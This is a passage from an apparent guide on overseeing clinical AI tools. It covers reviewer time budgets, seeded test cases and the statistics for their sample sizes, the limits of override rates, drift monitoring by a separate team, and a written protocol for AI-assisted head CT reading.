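or two hours a day. Those two hours must appear on somebody's rota, as a clinic session would. If they don't, the reviewer will find the time by staying late, shortening appointments or reading less carefully, and only the last of these leaves no trace on the timesheet.

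Two hours is enough only if every draft turns out to be fine. If one draft in ten needs another five minutes, because the doctor has to open the record or ring the patient, the total rises by half an hour. If 90 drafts arrive on Mondays instead of 60, checking them takes three hours before any extra work. A rota based on the average would leave the reviewer short of time every Monday.

The clinic should also test the two-minute figure by timing the reviews in which doctors caught a known error. If it timed every review, doctors who skim would bring the average down and make two minutes look like more than enough. If the reviews that caught the error took three minutes on average, the clinic should plan for three hours of review a day.

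The clinic can then set a maximum, such as 30 drafts for each rostered hour, but it also has to decide what happens to drafts above that limit. The software could hold them for the next reviewer, pass them to a colleague who has time, or stop drafting so that staff write the replies themselves. Urgent messages need a separate route. The clinic should never let the software send the extra drafts without review.

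Clinics that cannot spare two hours can have the AI draft fewer replies, perhaps only the routine ones that staff can check in seconds, or not use it at all. Either is safer than keeping all 60 drafts and claiming that staff check them when they don't.

### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

A seeded case contains a known error and is one that someone places in the review queue. Because the hospital knows where the errors are, it can count how many the reviewer catches, which ordinary records rarely show.

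The number of cases matters. If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance that she catches all of n seeded errors is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

With a miss rate of 10% and 29 cases, this is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. If she catches all 29, the hospital can therefore reject a miss rate of 10% or more at 95% confidence. With 28 cases the chance would be 5.2%, which is slightly too high. The table gives the number of cases needed to rule out other miss rates, including the number needed if the hospital allows one miss:

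| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed if she catches all | Cases needed if she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Before testing a reviewer, the hospital has to choose how many cases to use and how many misses to allow. If it keeps adding cases until a reviewer passes, almost everyone will pass eventually.

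A good reviewer can fail this test. Someone who misses only 5% of errors would catch all 29 just 23% of the time. Judging by the catch rates in earlier sections, most lone reviewers would miss several, so the hospital will usually be estimating a catch rate rather than confirming an excellent one. A reviewer who catches 20 of 29 has a catch rate of 69%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 83%. That estimate is imprecise, but the whole interval is below 90%, so the hospital cannot rely on her to stop nine errors in ten.

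The arithmetic holds only if the cases are independent and representative. Twenty-nine drafts with the same misspelt drug name amount to little more than one test, because a reviewer who spots the first will look for the rest. The best seeded cases are copies of the tool's past errors, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. As in the paired-error audit, a haemorrhage detector needs separate sets for missed bleeds and false alarms.

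Pooling cases from several reviewers measures their average performance. If ten radiologists share 29 cases, each sees about three, and a radiologist who misses half of all errors has a one in eight chance of catching the errors in all three. The department would need many more cases to identify her.

A reviewer who rejects everything gets full marks on a test made up only of errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a protocol for testing how well AI judges chemistry results that avoids this problem. Each test pairs a sound case with a copy that differs in exactly one fact, so the tester can count false alarms as well as missed errors. A hospital could do the same with discharge summaries, making sure no reviewer sees both versions.

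Lavinda also scores noticing an error separately from correcting it. In one of her tests, ChatGPT eventually recognised a mistake about the scale of an experiment but still got the calculation wrong when it tried to correct it. A doctor may likewise notice that a dose is wrong and replace it with another wrong dose.

Seeded cases have to stay rare because reviewers miss fewer errors when errors are common. Evans's radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a session full of cancers and 30% in their ordinary queue, so a one-hour examination would have greatly understated their usual miss rate. In a clinic with 60 drafts a day, one seeded draft a day is under 2% of the queue. A single reviewer would finish 29 seeded drafts in about six weeks and spend about an hour on them in total.

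Seeding does not replace a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cases with a target did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. A hospital should therefore use a reader's results on the seeded cases to decide whether to add a second reader or give the first one fewer cases.

### Keeping seeded cases out of patient care

A hospital should never plant an error in a real patient's draft, because the reviewer might miss it. Evans and colleagues instead copied old mammograms and gave the copies fictitious names, dates of birth and identification numbers, with matching histories and records. They blocked the official report for each copy. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal result, the software displayed a message that the case was part of the study. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case as unusual while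 reading it.

All 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study. Reviewers in routine care should also know that seeded cases exist, but not which ones they are. They will probably resent the test less if the results are used to set workload and not to decide pay or discipline.

The safest way to test reviewers of AI drafts is to create dummy patients in a part of the record system that cannot send messages, place orders or produce bills. The software should intercept each seeded case as soon as the reviewer signs or rejects it, then tell her what the error was. Someone on duty needs a list of the seeded cases, because a reviewer may phone a ward about a patient who does not exist. At the end of each day, that person should check that every seeded case has left the queue and that none has entered the hospital's statistics or the data used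 to train the model.

The radiologists in Evans's study read mammograms in batches, hours or days after the women had left, so an extra case did not delay anyone's treatment. In emergency work, a dummy head scan with a bleed could pull a radiologist away from a real patient with one. To limit that risk, a department could insert dummy scans only when the queue is short, keep them out of the urgent list and turn off the automatic message to the treating team. It could also add them to a batch of routine scans instead, though the result may not apply to a busy night.

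Evans and colleagues found the process laborious but thought that hospitals could make it part of routine quality checks. Airports already routinely test baggage screeners by showing them simulated weapons and explosives among the real bags. The Welsh laboratories and Evans's hospital show that seeding is also possible in medicine, although they tested whether people could find disease rather than an AI's mistakes.

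### Why override rates are a poor substitute

Many hospitals will prefer to count how often clinicians override the AI, since the software can do this without any dummy patients. But an override rate mixes up two different things. The table shows two invented reviewers, each with 1,000 AI outputs of which 100 are wrong:

| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | Override rate | Catch rate |
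|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80 | 20 | 10% | 80% |
| Reviewer B | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% |

Reviewer B is no more likely to reject a wrong output than a correct one, and she misses 90 errors. Both reviewers' override rates still look ideal on a dashboard because they equal the AI's error rate.

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because an update may have improved the model or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

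Cervical laboratories ran into a similar problem. Renshaw and colleagues checked whether the share of slides that a screener called abnormal, which is easy to count, could stand in for her sensitivity. The correlation between the two depended on how good the laboratory was:

| Laboratory sensitivity | Screeners | Correlation between abnormal rate and sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 11 | 0.83 |
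| 88% | 15 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 11 | −0.03 |

All three groups are small, and the researchers selected the one in the last row for its high sensitivity. The pattern still makes sense, because missing many abnormal slides lowers the number a screener reports. When screeners miss few, that number depends mostly on other things, such as how readily each one calls a doubtful cell abnormal.

Similarly, override rates could reveal a reviewer who accepts everything while her colleagues reject one output in ten, but they are unlikely to distinguish a good reviewer from a very good one. If a reviewer's rate is unusual, the hospital can look at her cases or send her some seeded ones. It should not set a target for the rate, because a reviewer can meet any target by rejecting outputs at random.

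### Giving the monitoring duty to a separate team

Seeded cases test the reviewer, but someone also has to monitor the model. Schlicker's heart-sound experiment showed that clinicians may not notice a system is failing while using it. Monitoring should go to a team with access to data from every patient. The team should include people who did not choose the tool and whose budget does not depend on the time it saves.

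In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation after they entered routine use. All four drifted from the performance they had shown in testing, although nobody had retrained them or changed their thresholds. Calibration usually slipped first. When a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. A model can lose calibration and still rank sicker patients above healthier ones. Clinicians who rely on a fixed threshold may then get too many or too few alerts without seeing anything odd in any one case.

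Missing model inputs and late results gave the earliest warnings of trouble. Evidence from patients' outcomes arrived later because it depended on diagnoses and paperwork. Changes in how staff collected and recorded data were more closely associated with poor performance than changes in the patients. The study covers only four anonymous systems in one organisation, and it cannot prove that the missing data caused the decline. But the hospital can count missing inputs on the day they go missing, so it has little reason to wait for better evidence before it starts.

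One clinician would probably not notice a rise in missing test results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sepsis model uses a blood test whose result is normally missing for 5% of patients when the model runs. A change in the laboratory's software raises this to 25%, but the model still produces a score for everyone. A doctor with eight patients would see about two missing results a day instead of one every two or three days, if she looked at the inputs at all. A team watching 1,000 patients would see 250 missing results a day instead of 50.

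The team can also connect reports that look unrelated. If three radiologists each notice one missed bleed in a month, each may put it down to bad luck, but the team may find that all three scans came from the same scanner, a week after an engineer adjusted it. Gaube and colleagues list other signals to watch, including changes in the alert rate, slower processing, clusters of overrides, IT complaints, and odd patterns of use after an update. They suggest reviewing these weekly or monthly, and immediately after an incident or software change.

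Totals can reveal some problems but miss others. For example, if a detector gets better on one scanner and worse on another, its overall alert rate may stay the same. The team should break its figures down by site, equipment, time of day and patient group. It also needs clinicians who can open the individual cases behind an unusual figure.

There is little direct evidence on how well such monitoring works. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 peer-reviewed studies published up to February 2026, only some of which monitored a system in live use. The live studies came mostly from rich countries and focused disproportionately on radiology. The review found that monitoring led to action more readily when the hospital had already decided who would respond and how. If the monitoring team can only write reports, clinicians may go on using a model that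 the team has documented as failing.

### A written protocol for AI-supported head CT

The haemorrhage detector is a good example of why all this should be written down. Gaube and colleagues' framework includes a completed template for AI-supported head CT, in which the reporting radiologist oversees individual scans and a senior team oversees the system.

The template is not evidence that such an arrangement catches more errors. Gaube and colleagues tried it in four fields, including recruitment and air traffic control, to see whether people could fill it in and whether doing so was useful, but they did not measure whether the completed templates prevented any harm. The trial did expose some weaknesses. In the recruitment example, two people shared responsibility for oversight, and writing down their roles revealed that each might leave the job to the other.

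The protocol below adapts the head CT template by adding a recorded first answer, a second reader, a workload limit and seeded tests, because the original lets the radiologist decide whether to accept, reject or ignore each output. The times and numbers are examples for a department to replace with its own.

| Item | Written rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The detector analyses adult emergency head scans. Radiologists read scans with heavy motion blur or recent surgery without it, because it may be unreliable on them. |
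| Originators | The model analyses each scan and may move it up the queue. The reporting radiologist reads the images and records "bleed" or "no bleed" before the software shows her the model's answer. |
| Reviewer | The software compares the two answers. If they differ, the reporting radiologist looks at the scan again and records whether she changes her mind, and why. |
| Disagreement | If she and the model still disagree, a named second radiologist reads the scan within 15 minutes, before seeing either answer. The treating team knows at once that the result is in dispute. The second radiologist's decision stands. |
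| Approver | The reporting radiologist signs the report. If the second radiologist decided the case, both sign. |
| Workload | Each radiologist has a maximum number of scans per rostered hour. The duty manager calls in help or diverts routine scans when the queue exceeds it. |
| Authority to switch off | Any radiologist may hide the model's output for her own scans. The senior radiologist on duty may suspend it for the whole department at any hour. Only the monitoring team may restart it. |
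| Log | The software stores the model's version and output, each reader's answers, the reasons for any change, and the time of each step. |
| Monitoring | A separate team checks alert rates, missing or late images, disagreements and error reports every week, and compares results with later diagnoses every month. |
| Testing | Each radiologist receives seeded scans, mixed with sound ones, throughout the year. |
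| Updates | No new version goes live until the team has tested it on stored scans with known diagnoses and repeated the paired-error audit. Seeded testing starts again after the launch. |

The disagreement rule takes the most staff time. At the error rates used earlier, a radiologist who was always right would disagree with the model on 102 of every 1,000 scans, or about six in a shift of 60. If the second radiologist needs five minutes for each, her own rota has to include half an hour for them in every shift. A department that cannot provide this might refer only disagreements over the model's more confident flags, but then nobody would settle the others independently.

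The monthly comparison with later diagnoses is meant to find shared errors, which no disagreement rule can catch. For example, a patient may return with a bleed that was visible on the first scan but was missed.

Nights and weekends need the same rules, or the protocol will cover only the hours when the most people are around to help. Gaube and colleagues note that some hospitals send scans to an outside company out of hours, and that the company may use a different AI. The hospital's contract with that company should require it to record first answers, keep the same log and name someone who can settle a disagreement.

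The department should agree in advance on what triggers a suspension, so that the senior radiologist does not have to decide from scratch at night whether a model is bad enough to suspend. If the department scans 1,000 patients a month and 100 have bleeds, a model with 97% sensitivity should miss about three. Eight or more misses would happen by chance in only about one month in 100, so eight could trigger automatic suspension, while five or six might prompt the team to review the cases. A sudden failure, such as images no longer reaching the AI's server, should lead to suspension without waiting for a count of misses.

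Staff also need to know how to work once the model is off. They go back to ordering the queue by clinical urgency, and someone tells the emergency department that the lack of a flag on a scan no longer means anything. A department that has never practised this may hesitate to switch off a failing model, so it should run a few shifts a year without the AI.
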